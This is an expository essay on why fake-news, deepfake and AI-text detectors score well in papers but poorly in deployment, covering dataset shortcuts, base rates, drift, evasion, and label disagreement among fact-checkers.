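ISOT shows how badly a dataset can mislead. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, trained twelve programs on headlines or single statements from ISOT and four other datasets. Six were transformers, the type of neural network behind modern LLMs, and six used older methods. Four of the transformers scored 99.9% on ISOT. Nobody can tell that reliably from a headline alone whether a story is true, so the programs must have been picking up something else, probably Reuters' house style.

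When Iceland tested the two best transformers on datasets they hadn't trained on, most of their F1 scores were close to 50 out of 100, which Iceland treats as equivalent to guessing. The older methods held up somewhat better, and programs that combine many small decision trees usually beat guessing. But some of those programs' best results came on two datasets made up mostly of true news, where a program can score well by answering "true" most of the time.

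A simple way to look for such shortcuts is to give a crude program almost no information and see whether it still succeeds. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) collected 75 datasets and examined 45 in depth. One check gave the program only the 40 most common words in the dataset, and another gave it only the date of each item. The ISOT dataset failed both checks because the program still succeeded.

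Twitter15 and Twitter16, two collections of rumours on Twitter, were among the worst. A program that saw only the first digits of each tweet's ID number, which encode when the tweet was posted, reached an F1 above 80%. This can happen when a collection's true and false tweets come from different periods. OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no training on these tweets and had to judge the claims themselves, scored between 49% and 67% on the same two collections.

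In a larger dataset, TruthSeeker2023, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician is labeled "false", except tweets about Trump, whose labels vary more. Tweets with the word "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labeled "true". A platform that used a detector trained on this dataset could suppress ordinary political talk.

Zhou and colleagues found much the same thing in FakeNewsNet, a widely used dataset drawn from fact-checking sites. The words that most strongly predicted "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", because the fact-checkers had spent much of their time on celebrity gossip. Logistic regression on the headlines alone was correct about 78% of the time. A far more complex neural network that also used the article text reached 81%. The added text and complexity gained only about three points, so most of the score probably came from the vocabulary.

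They also measured how much a detector gains from having seen a website before. They used NELA, a collection of news articles labelled by site rather than individually. Researchers usually split such articles at random, so the same sites appear in both the training and test sets. With that split, their best model reached 96.94% accuracy. When they tested it only on sites that weren't in the training set, it averaged 80.36%, with large swings depending on which sites they held back. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The model had learned something that applied to new sites, but about a third of its advantage over guessing came from recognising sites it had already seen.

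### New publishers and new topics

Those experiments used a few collections. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) introduced a much bigger test, misinfo-general, to find out which kinds of novelty reduce detectors' accuracy. It contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, covering 2017 to 2022. The labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site that rates news outlets. To make it harder for models to rely on shortcuts, the researchers removed duplicates and masked web addresses and publishers' references to themselves.

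They trained a standard neural classifier on part of the collection and tested it on two sets of articles, one similar to the training data and one that differed from it in a single respect. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program can get high accuracy by always choosing the more common answer, but it can't get a high MCC that way.

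| What was new in the second test | MCC on similar articles | MCC on new articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| An event (Covid-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

Even the first row shows a weak result. A type of model that does very well on smaller datasets got less than halfway from guessing to a perfect score when the data covered hundreds of publishers and had no obvious shortcuts. It did moderately worse on new topics and new publishers. Its scores dropped most when the training data left out one side of politics, and a platform that used such a model for moderation would struggle to convince users that it was neutral.

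Covid did not hurt the detectors' performance, which suggests that established publishers covered the pandemic in much the same way as everything else. The drop for new publishers was also smaller than Verhoeven and colleagues had expected, and they showed that this was because the model had trained on many publishers. When they retrained it on only the most prolific publisher in each category, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from about 0.1 to about 0.5. A varied training set therefore helps, though many of the best-known datasets, including ISOT, don't have one.

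The labels also caused some of the low scores. When the researchers read 157 of the articles, they judged only 30 to be likely or certainly not credible. All but four of the 30 came from publishers rated "unreliable" or similar, so the ratings are informative, but many articles from such publishers were unobjectionable. A detector that correctly passed those articles would have been marked wrong.

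On a sample of 28,000 articles, two reasoning models from 2025 outperformed the trained classifier. DeepSeek's scored 0.52 and one of Google's scored 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the classifier. But the models could often identify the people and outlets that an article quoted and already had information about their reputations, so Verhoeven and colleagues think the test probably overstates the models' ability.

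Fact-checking systems that search for evidence can also do well on one subject and poorly on another. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking contest, on four datasets. Its macro F1 was 0.70 on biomedical claims written by experts and 0.31 on climate claims from social media. A logistic regression given only the text of the climate claims scored 0.59. The researchers think that wording and label are strongly linked in this dataset, and that SANCTUARY's search often returned unhelpful scientific papers. The contest allowed only openly available models and one minute per claim, so these figures understate what the best systems of 2026 can do. They still show that a high score on one subject is poor evidence of how well a system will do on another.

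For LLMs, a low score can be misleading too. Thibault and colleagues had two experts read the reasoning behind GPT-4's answers when its verdict didn't match the label. On one dataset, the experts agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 of 100 such cases. Given the claim "Vietnam is a place", GPT-4 answered that Vietnam is not just a place but a country, and was marked wrong. In another case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came from a fake video, but the dataset didn't mention the video. At first, the experts agreed on only 60% of the cases. Even so, label-matching scores probably overstated what trained detectors could do and understated what later LLMs could do.

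### Why such scores kept coming

Zhou and colleagues had described the site problem in print by 2021, but in 2024 Verhoeven and colleagues were still criticizing existing benchmarks for overestimating performance. Nobody in this literature has surveyed researchers or reviewers to ask why they kept using these benchmarks, so the explanation has to be inferred from how the work gets done.

Part of the reason is that checking an article properly takes an expert and considerable time, while the ISOT dataset is free and comes with 45,000 labels. Akers and colleagues noted in 2018 that machine-learning tools had become so easy to use that almost anyone could try to build a fake news detector. They worried that people who did not understand evaluation would deploy inaccurate systems.

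A paper with a new detector normally has to show that it beats earlier ones, and the easiest way is to use the same data and split. Thibault and colleagues describe "copy-pasting evaluation from past literature" as current practice. They also point out that reviewers may reject a strong method because it can't match a baseline that scored well by using shortcuts.

Suppose a researcher has two detectors. One scores 99% on ISOT by recognising Reuters articles. The other ignores style, tries to check the facts, and scores 85%. The second would be more useful to a platform, but the first is much easier to publish. The less useful detector can therefore get published even if the researcher is honest and doesn't know that its score depends on recognising Reuters.

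Other researchers were also unlikely to catch the problem. When Xiao and Mayer tried to find a paper's code and data, or get them from its authors, they succeeded less than 30% of the time. This was partly because Twitter shut down the data service that many of these studies depended on.

Benchmark rankings often don't hold up on other data, so a reader can't safely conclude from a benchmark table even that the first detector is better than the second. If the rankings did hold up, benchmarks could still serve their purpose of ranking methods, even if every score were inflated. In Iceland's tests, the transformers won on the datasets they had trained on, but the boosted decision trees did best elsewhere. The winner and the runner-up of the 2025 fact-checking contest changed places depending on the dataset and the measure.

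The fixes take little work. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping whole sites and dates out of training, and first running a simple word-counting model to see how much of the score it can match. Thibault and colleagues ask researchers to read at least 25 examples that their detector got right and 25 that it got wrong. They think this alone would have exposed many of the unanswerable claims and misleading labels they found.

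### The arithmetic of rare targets

Even a detector that used no shortcuts would have trouble if fake news is rare. Akers and colleagues also warned in 2018 that the skewed share of fake news in the real world can make performance figures misleading.

A moderator cares about precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules. In a set of *N* posts, precision depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*.

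- *N* × *b* posts break the rules, and the detector catches a share *r* of them, so there are *N* × *b* × *r* correct flags.
- *N* × (1 − *b*) posts are innocent, and the detector flags a share *f* of them, so there are *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* false alarms.

In the ratio of correct flags to all flags, *N* cancels out, which leaves:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a platform has 10 million posts, of which 0.1% break a rule. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% is good by most standards. It would catch 9,000 of the 10,000 posts that break the rule, but it would also flag 99,900 of the 9,990,000 innocent posts. Only about 8% of its 108,900 flags would be correct.

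The detector's accuracy is 99%, which would look splendid in a paper. A program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the platform can have only 1,000 false alarms alongside its 9,000 correct detections. One thousand is about 0.01% of 9,990,000, so the false positive rate has to fall by a factor of 100. Raising the threshold would normally achieve this only by lowering recall, and deepfake detectors face the same trade-off.

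The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a post breaks the rule by *r*/*f*, which here is 90. The odds are 1 to 999 before the flag and 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, after it. The flag is strong evidence, but the starting odds were so low that the post still probably doesn't break the rule.

With the same detector and different base rates, the results are:

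| Share of posts that break the rule | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |

Most laboratory tests used datasets in which fake articles were far more common than on a platform. ISOT has 21,417 true articles and 23,481 fake ones. A detector with the same error rates in both settings could have a precision of 99% on ISOT and 8% on a platform.

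Even a perfect laboratory score wouldn't show that a detector is accurate enough for a platform, because the test sets are too small to measure a false positive rate of 0.01%. Iceland held back a fifth of ISOT for testing, which comes to roughly 4,280 true articles. If a detector flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.07%, by the rule of thumb that zero errors in *n* trials is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3/*n*. At a base rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, a rate of 0.07% would mean a precision of only 56%. It would take about 30,000 innocent articles without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.01%. Those articles would also have to resemble what the platform's users post, which is harder to achieve.

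Nobody knows the base rate precisely. Xiao and Mayer cite work by Lia Bozarth and colleagues, who estimated that misinformation made up between 2% and 40% of one collection of news about the 2016 election, depending on whose list of unreliable sites they used. The detector above would have a precision of 65% at the low end and 98% at the high end. The two website detectors in Xiao and Mayer's review that were tested on the live web both did much worse there than in the laboratory. The most likely reason is that the live web contains a different mixture of sites, most of which have nothing to do with news.

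Whether a precision of 8% is acceptable depends on what the platform does with the flags. If it deletes every flagged post, it deletes about eleven innocent posts for each one that breaks the rule. Someone who writes 100 innocent posts would have a 63% chance of losing at least one, assuming the errors fall independently. That would be intolerable for most kinds of speech. But if the flags go to human moderators, the detector is quite useful. They have 108,900 posts to read instead of 10 million, and these include nine-tenths of the posts that break the rule. At a minute each, the work falls from about 167,000 hours to about 1,800.

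### Letting users go first

A better defense of detectors is that platforms don't have to run them on everything. They could check only the posts users report, which are far more likely to break the rules than the rest. Xiao and Mayer found that moderation at online services still relies largely on user reports and human moderators, so platforms already have these reports.

Suppose users flag 50,000 of the 10 million posts, and 5,000 of those break the rule, a base rate of 10%. The same detector catches 4,500 of the 5,000 and wrongly marks 450 of the other 45,000 as violations. Its precision is now 91%, although the detector hasn't changed. Li and Bakker's note-writing system benefits from user flags in the same way.

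Checking only reported posts means the platform catches fewer bad ones. In this example, users never reported half of the 10,000 bad posts, so the platform catches 45% of them instead of 90%. Somebody also has to see a post before reporting it, so the method can't stop falsehoods before they start to spread.

The 91% is probably too high as well, because it assumes that the false positive rate stays at 1%. Innocent posts that users report are more likely than other innocent posts to be angry, strange or about a disputed subject, and a detector may well misjudge them for the same reasons. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them, precision would be 67%. A platform can measure the actual precision by having people check a random sample of the flags, which would be more informative about its detector than any of the scores in the 248 papers.

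## Targets that change and opponents who adapt

When a platform has people check a sample of its flags in January, it learns how precise its detector was that month. The figure may be out of date by summer, for any of three reasons.

Drift is change over time in the content a detector processes, compared with its training data, and it can happen without anyone trying to avoid detection. For example, a company releases a better image generator, people switch to it because the pictures look good, and the detector's training data includes none of its output. Incidental damage happens when ordinary handling weakens or removes the traces a detector relies on, as when an app compresses a video to save bandwidth or a user adds a caption or a beauty filter. Adversarial adaptation is change that people make to avoid detection.

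Drift, damage and adaptation can all lower recall, so a platform can't tell them apart just by counting its misses. Researchers can separate them by changing one thing at a time. Testing a detector on fakes from newer tools measures drift, and testing it on the same fakes before and after compression measures damage. A test measures adaptation only if somebody chooses changes because they lower a detector's score. In most published tests nobody was trying to beat a detector, although writers on deepfakes often call the contest an arms race.

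### Facebook's contest of 2020

In 2019, Facebook publicly tested LeCun's reassurance about faked media. With Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities, it offered $1 million in prizes for programs that could detect deepfake videos. Entrants trained their programs on more than 100,000 ten-second clips of paid actors who had agreed to have their faces swapped. They could check their progress on a public leaderboard, which scored each program on 4,000 other clips. After the contest closed in March 2020, Facebook ran the programs on 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen.

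Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best scores among 2,114 participants were 82.56% on the public clips and 65.18% on the hidden clips. Half the clips in each set were fake, so guessing would have scored 50%.

The two figures come from different programs, so the 17-point gap doesn't measure any single program's drop. Its size is also slightly uncertain, because a Meta dataset page (2020) calls the 82.56% "average precision", which is a different measure from accuracy. The change in rankings is arguably the more useful result. Selim Seferbekov's program, which won on the hidden set, had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the next four had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. This matches what Iceland later found with fake-news detectors.

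Several things made the hidden clips harder for the programs to judge. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), half of them came from the internet instead of from Facebook's actors. The rest showed new actors, and some had effects that the public clips lacked, such as a dog mask and a flower crown. The flower crown gave the programs more trouble than any other overlay, though it covers only part of the forehead. The dog mask, which hides the nose and mouth, was one of the easier ones.

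Facebook described these effects as imitations of what bad actors might do, but it applied them at random, whereas a real opponent would keep only the ones that worked. The hidden set therefore tested new sources and incidental damage together, without any adaptation by opponents. Part of the gap may also reflect luck rather than differences in the clips. Participants submitted 35,109 programs, about 17 each, and when that many compete on the same 4,000 clips, chance helps determine which one scores highest.

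Dolhansky and colleagues also warned that on a real platform fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. At that rate, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01% would raise more than 100 false alarms for every fake it caught. Deepfakes have become much more common since 2020, which raises detectors' precision, but new tools have made them harder to recognise.

### Drift with no opponent

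*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Alan Turing Institute in London, provides the cleanest measurement of drift. It used two editions of DeepSpeak, a collection of webcam videos of people talking, together with fakes that researchers had made from such videos. The fakes in the second edition came from tools about six months newer. The researchers who made the fakes wanted them to look realistic and were not trying to evade a detector.

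A detector trained on the first edition caught 98.7% of that edition's fakes but only 64.2% of the second edition's. Its false positive rate rose only from 2.7% to 4.2%. This kind of failure is hard to notice, because users complain when a platform wrongly flags their videos but not when a fake passes as real. The number of flags would have dropped, and a manager could easily have concluded that there were fewer fakes.

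When Richings and colleagues trained the same kind of program on the second edition, it caught 99.2% of the new fakes. So the old detector lost a third of its recall because its training examples were out of date, not because the new fakes were especially hard to detect.

One pair of datasets can't establish a general rate of decay. About half of the second edition's fakes were avatars, which are videos that a program makes from a single photograph, and the first edition had none. The result may be due more to this new kind of fake than to steady improvement in the old kinds. The newer detector caught 97.8% of the older fakes but wrongly flagged 24% of the older genuine videos.

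Detectors of AI-made pictures can do even worse. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve published detectors as released by their developers. In the developers' papers, seven of the twelve had an AUC of 0.99 or more. On 10,000 recent images from a 2026 research contest, their AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.62. Five were reliably below 0.5, so they tended to rate real pictures as more suspicious than AI-made ones.

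With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the best of the twelve detectors caught 3.8% of the fakes. When it flags a picture, the odds that the picture is AI-made rise by a factor of only 3.8, compared with 90 for the detector in the earlier worked example. Von Stryk and Keuper attribute the collapse to new generators. Altered images may also explain some of it, since the contest was about robust detection.

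They also ran the detectors on 9,115 ordinary smartphone photographs and found that the false alarm rate depended on how they set the threshold. They used the point where a detector misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real pictures. When they set this threshold using pictures from an older type of generator, a detector called UnivFD flagged only 0.2% of the phone photographs, but it also caught essentially none of the recent fakes. When they set it using recent images, UnivFD flagged 39.1% of the phone photographs, and rates across the twelve detectors ranged from 17% to 91%.

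Phones now use neural networks to clean up photographs. Von Stryk and Keuper tested whether this makes real pictures look AI-made to detectors and found mostly evidence against it. Only two detectors flagged photographs from phones with heavier processing more often, and four flagged them less often. But almost none of the photographs came from phones released after 2020, so the question is still open for current phones.

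### Captions, filters and compression

Many detectors depend on faint regularities that image generators leave in the pixels. Compression discards detail that viewers won't miss, which can include these traces. A caption or sticker can cover them or add edges that look like signs of editing.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* They ran the same detectors on test clips from older datasets before and after adding things that people commonly put on social media videos. The table gives the accuracy of one standard neural network, which they trained separately on two datasets.

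| What the researchers added to the clips | Trained on Celeb-DF | Trained on DeeperForensics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.2% | 99.8% |
| Watermark | 60.4% | 65.8% |
| Subtitles | 49.5% | 72.6% |
| Scrolling viewer comments | 46.3% | 82.0% |
| Stickers and decorative filters | 58.0% | 67.3% |

A watermark lowered the network's performance by about 30 points, even with no new generator or opponent involved. In another test, heavy skin smoothing raised the share of real faces that the network labeled fake from 27.1% to 39.3%. Pictures of people who use beauty filters would therefore be flagged more often than pictures of other people.

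Yang and colleagues combined clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms with fakes from 26 tools to make a collection called DeepFake-MIX. Detectors that scored up to 99.6% on FaceForensics++, a 2019 benchmark, did far worse on DeepFake-MIX, but the paper gives the lower score as 68.2% in one place, 69% in another and 80% in a third. The 69% is for one detector on the social media clips, and the 80% is for the whole collection, which probably includes easier laboratory fakes. The social media clips also contain newer fakes than the 2019 benchmark, so the fall of about 30 points reflects both the newer fakes and damage to the clips.

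Developers can fix some of this with little effort by degrading their training data. When Yang and colleagues added random captions and stickers to the training clips, accuracy on real-world clips rose by about five points. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* that training on pictures they had compressed several times, as happens when people repost them, raised AUC by 3.2 points on average with no extra computing.

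### Fakes from real life

Researchers can learn little from experiments like these about how often each cause operates on a real platform. To find out, they have to collect fakes that people actually posted, but then they usually can't tell why a detector missed one.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and later the public, and from social media posts flagged as possibly manipulated. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images on this material than on the datasets in the detectors' original papers. It fell from close to 1 to close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

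The collection is harder to classify than a random sample of fakes, because people tended to submit things they couldn't judge for themselves. Seven people labelled it, and when the team leader checked a tenth of the labels, he or she disagreed with 7% to 9% of them. Chandra and colleagues conclude that a good detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy. The commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones but didn't reach that level. The comparison is slightly unfair for audio, because the labellers sometimes used commercial detectors to help them decide.

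Purdue University researchers got a similar result on political material in *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They collected 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated since 2018, including genuine ones that people had called fake. The best academic or government detector had an AUC of 0.75 on the images and 0.74 on the videos. Paid tools generally did better, possibly because their makers keep updating them.

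Old training data, compression and deliberate disguise could all have contributed to these failures. But someone who posts a deepfake of a politician on X has an obvious reason to use the newest tool, because the result looks more convincing, and the platform then compresses the file automatically. The detector may therefore miss a fake posted by someone who has never heard of it.

### What deliberate evasion does

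Tests with a real opponent are rarer. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), a paper by two BitMind employees about the detection system BitMind sells, reports one. They used RAID, a public set of pictures that other researchers had altered slightly to fool a group of seven detectors. BitMind's detector was not one of the seven, so the test measures whether alterations made to fool some detectors also fool another.

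| Size of the deliberate changes | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.969 | 71% |
| Small | 0.894 | 44% |
| Medium | 0.821 | 26% |
| Large | 0.695 | 11% |

An opponent can weaken a detector without access to it. Small changes reduced AUC by less than a tenth, but this understates the damage, because recall at a usable threshold fell by more than a third. An opponent who could test changes on BitMind's own system would presumably weaken it further.

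Incidental changes to an image can hurt a detector as much as a deliberate attack, and someone who saw only the drop in performance might well suspect sabotage. Miyachi and Uys quote results for an older face-swap detector whose AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.361 when researchers shrank the pictures. BitMind's own detector fell from 0.936 to 0.799 on the same test.

### A detector as a process

Most of the detectors in these tests were trained once and not updated after publication, so testing them years later is a little like testing old antivirus software without its updates. Miyachi and Uys argue that evaluations should judge the process that keeps a detector current.

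BitMind runs an open competition in which some participants earn rewards for making fakes that fool the current detectors, and others for submitting detectors that catch them. BitMind builds its product from the winning detectors and trains it further. To measure the benefit, Miyachi and Uys ran three versions on the same test of recent generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 for video. The AUC for images rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.891 for January 2026 and 0.902 for April 2026. For video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.904 and then 0.936.

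The two later versions had trained on other output from some of these generators, while the November version had not. The gains therefore measure how well BitMind catches up with new generators, not whether it can anticipate them. The company also ran the April version on fakes that participants made more than two months later. It flagged 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, which is encouraging, but this stream contained no genuine media, so the test gives no false positive rate. At the same threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

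Miyachi and Uys report weaker results at a 1% false positive rate, where the detector caught 58% of fake images and 24% of fake videos on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Its AUC for video was 0.822, compared with 0.79 for the best commercial detector that Chandra and colleagues had tested. So a detector that its maker keeps up to date, and that is probably among the best available, misses about three in four fake videos at a false positive rate still too high for a large platform.

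Other evidence supports the general idea that updating detectors works. Pellegrini and colleagues took 36 image generators released from 2017 to 2024 and added them to a detector's training data four at a time, in order of release. After each step, they tested the detector on the next four, which it had not been trained on. Their best setup had an average AUC of 0.974 in these tests, so traces of one generation of tools do carry over to the next. Two of the researchers work for IdentifAI, a detection company, and the test covers only fully generated images. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 tools on 100 difficult images, and commercial services had the best typical score. But only 21 of the images were real, so a single false alarm changes a tool's false positive rate by almost five percentage points.

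### AI-written text

AI text detectors have improved well beyond the one OpenAI withdrew. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and one open-source program. Pangram's detector did best, with false positive and false negative rates near zero. It stayed accurate on short passages and on text run through "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to pass as human. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing many more AI texts.

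In the earlier example of 100 essays, 20 of them by AI, OpenAI's detector would have wrongly flagged about 7 of the 80 honest students. A detector that meets the 0.5% limit would wrongly flag at most about one honest student in 200, and Pangram's would catch nearly all of the AI essays.

Detectors have improved unevenly. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use ChatGPT for writing to judge whether 300 articles were written by AI. The majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one article, which was better than most of the commercial and open-source detectors tested. A buyer who picks a text detector at random may still get a poor one. These results date from 2025, and companies will have to keep updating their detectors as new models appear.

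AI text may have been easier to detect than AI video partly because copying an essay leaves every word in place, while a video can lose detail each time somebody reposts it. An essay also gives the detector hundreds of word choices to work with. When people edit AI text heavily, it becomes unclear whether it should count as AI-written, but for essays that students hand in with little editing, the evidence since 2023 favours detection. Detecting AI text doesn't show whether it is true, since both people and AI can write true or false articles.

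### What each side pays

The easiest way for attackers to get past detectors is to use new generators, which they adopt anyway to make more convincing fakes. In the DeepSpeak test, a switch to newer tools raised the share of fakes that went undetected from about 1 in 80 to more than 1 in 3. Deliberate evasion takes time and skill and can make a fake look worse, so attackers have reason to try it only when newer generators aren't enough.

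An attacker can also try again. If a detector has a recall of *r* and the attacker makes *n* different versions of a fake, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − *r*ⁿ, as long as the detector's misses are independent. With a recall of 90%, ten versions give a 65% chance. Misses are not really independent, because versions of the same fake resemble each other. A platform can also close an account after a few failed attempts. But the platform has to catch every version, because one copy getting through may be enough for a propagandist.

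Each time the tools change, defenders have to collect new examples and retrain their detectors. Richings and colleagues found that the best results on a new generation of fakes required videos of about 100 different people. With fewer, it was better to start from the old detector, and with more, it was better to start from a general image model that had never trained on deepfakes. Retraining on everything takes more computing with every new generator, but training only on the newest makes a detector worse at catching fakes from the old ones. In one of Pellegrini and colleagues' models, it lowered the AUC on older generators from 0.92 to 0.82. When they instead kept a shrinking sample of old examples, training took 43% of the computing of full retraining, and AUC on the next generators was 0.9 points lower.

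*Time to Fake It* (2026) compared several methods of repeatedly updating deepfake detectors and found that they mostly widened the differences in how detectors treat demographic groups. A platform that updates its detector every month would also need to recheck false positives for each group every month.

The delay matters at least as much as the money. Suppose new tools appear every *T* months, everyone switches to them at once, and the defender takes *L* months to catch up. If recall is *g* when the detector is up to date and *s* when it is stale, then:

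average recall = *g* − (*L*/*T*) × (*g* − *s*)

Suppose new tools appear every six months and each one cuts recall from 98.7% to 64.2%, the DeepSpeak figures, until the defender updates the detector. A defender who needs two months to update would average 87% recall, while one who needs a week would average 97%. These estimates are generous because they assume that an update restores recall completely and that nobody deliberately evades detection. BitMind says that new generators enter its competition within hours, but the three image versions in its study are dated two to three months apart, so collecting examples quickly doesn't automatically mean updating the finished product quickly.

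Whether the detector or the person trying to evade it moves last depends on the use. If a detector is public, an attacker can test a fake on it and post only when the fake passes. The platform can scan old posts again after an update, but by then a false video about a war or an election has usually had its effect. A student, however, hands in an essay once and can't change it, and the university can run next year's detector on it. This is a reason to expect detection to work better against cheating than against propaganda, even with equally good software.

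### Why spam filters and file matching lasted

The same costs help explain why two kinds of automation have worked for many years against determined opponents. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. The figure is the company's own, but it is broadly believable to people who remember how much spam reached their inboxes in 2003.

Spammers constantly change their wording, so spam filters face both drift and adaptation. But a spammer earns very little per message and has to send huge numbers, so even a small extra cost per message can wipe out the profit. Filters can also block the sending computer or any linked website, whatever the message says, and replacing those costs the spammer money. Users report spam, which gives the filter fresh labels for free, and they mostly agree on what spam is. A mistake does little harm, since a wrongly blocked message is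 still in the spam folder.

Someone who spreads a fake video to sway an election may gain a great deal from a single success. The video doesn't need to link to anything, and viewers who believe it won't report it.

Matching known files avoids the problem of drift almost entirely. Once a person has decided that a particular image or video is, for example, terrorist propaganda, software computes a short code from it, called a hash, and compares the hash of every new upload with a list of known ones. Some hashes stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or compresses the file, so the software can still recognize it. The software only checks whether an upload is a copy of a known file, so the release of a new generator doesn't change the result. False alarms are rare because two unrelated files seldom have similar hashes. An opponent can alter a file until it no longer matches, but once somebody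 spots the altered copy, the platform can add it to the list.

Matching faced a hard test in March 2019, when a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast it live on Facebook. Facebook said that it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload. About 300,000 reached the site before Facebook removed them. The company found over 800 visibly different versions, some from people who had edited the video to get past the software and others from people who had filmed a screen. Matching could not catch the original broadcast, because no list contained it yet.

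## When people disagree about the right answer

Most people agree about what counts as spam, and few would object to Facebook treating the Christchurch video as terrorist propaganda. But the people who label examples for misinformation and hate speech detectors often disagree about them.

Some of that disagreement comes from mistakes. In *VERISCORE* (2024), several people checked the same claims against search results, and they sometimes disagreed because of slips such as misreading a name. Checking twice removes these errors, but it doesn't remove label ambiguity, where careful people with the same evidence can reasonably give an item different labels.

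### Five sources of ambiguity

Vague terms are the most familiar source of disagreement. A Reddit user with ADHD wrote that some herbs are proven to help with "regulating the cycle". In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to judge claims like this one against medical trials. The experts read "regulating" in various ways, including easing menstrual symptoms and skipping menstruation, so a trial could support the claim under one reading and be irrelevant under another.

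People can also agree on the facts and apply different standards. Donald Trump once said he had won awards for environmental protection. He had received one award, for donating land in New York State where he had once planned to build a golf course. The Washington Post gave the statement four Pinocchios, its rating for "whoppers", while PolitiFact rated it half true (Markowitz, Levine et al., 2023, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*). The two disagreed about how much credit a large exaggeration deserves for being slightly true.

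Sometimes the evidence does not exist yet. In April 2021 a rumour spread that the rapper DMX had taken a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes, a fact-checking site, rated it "unproven" on 9 April, and PolitiFact rated it "false" three days later. Both ratings were defensible when they were published. In other cases, the evidence may never exist. One patient in Joseph and colleagues' study thought grapefruit might change how two epilepsy drugs work, and no trial has tested this.

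Even a clearly worded claim can be hard to judge if it lacks context. Another Reddit user claimed that pineapple juice is good for sinus issues but did not give a time frame, so the experts could not tell whether the claim was about immediate or gradual relief. Raters may also need to know when a claim was made, since it can be true in March and false in April. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems answer questions about the news, therefore shows raters the date of each answer.

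Claims that are true but misleading are the hardest to label. During the vaccine rollout in early 2021, the Chicago Tribune ran a story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", according to CIDRAP, a news service on infectious diseases. The headline was accurate, and the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. But someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed him, and labelling it "true" would miss that problem. To label it "misleading", a labeller has to guess what other people will infer, and labellers can guess differently.

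### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two people give the same label. It can flatter them, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two fact-checkers each call 50 of 100 claims false, and they give the same answer on 90 claims. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "false" on 25% of claims and "true" on another 25%, so they would have agreed on 50% by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

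Suppose two moderators each mark 10 of 100 posts as hate speech and agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

| | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers ("Is it false?") | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Moderators ("Is it hate speech?") | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 |

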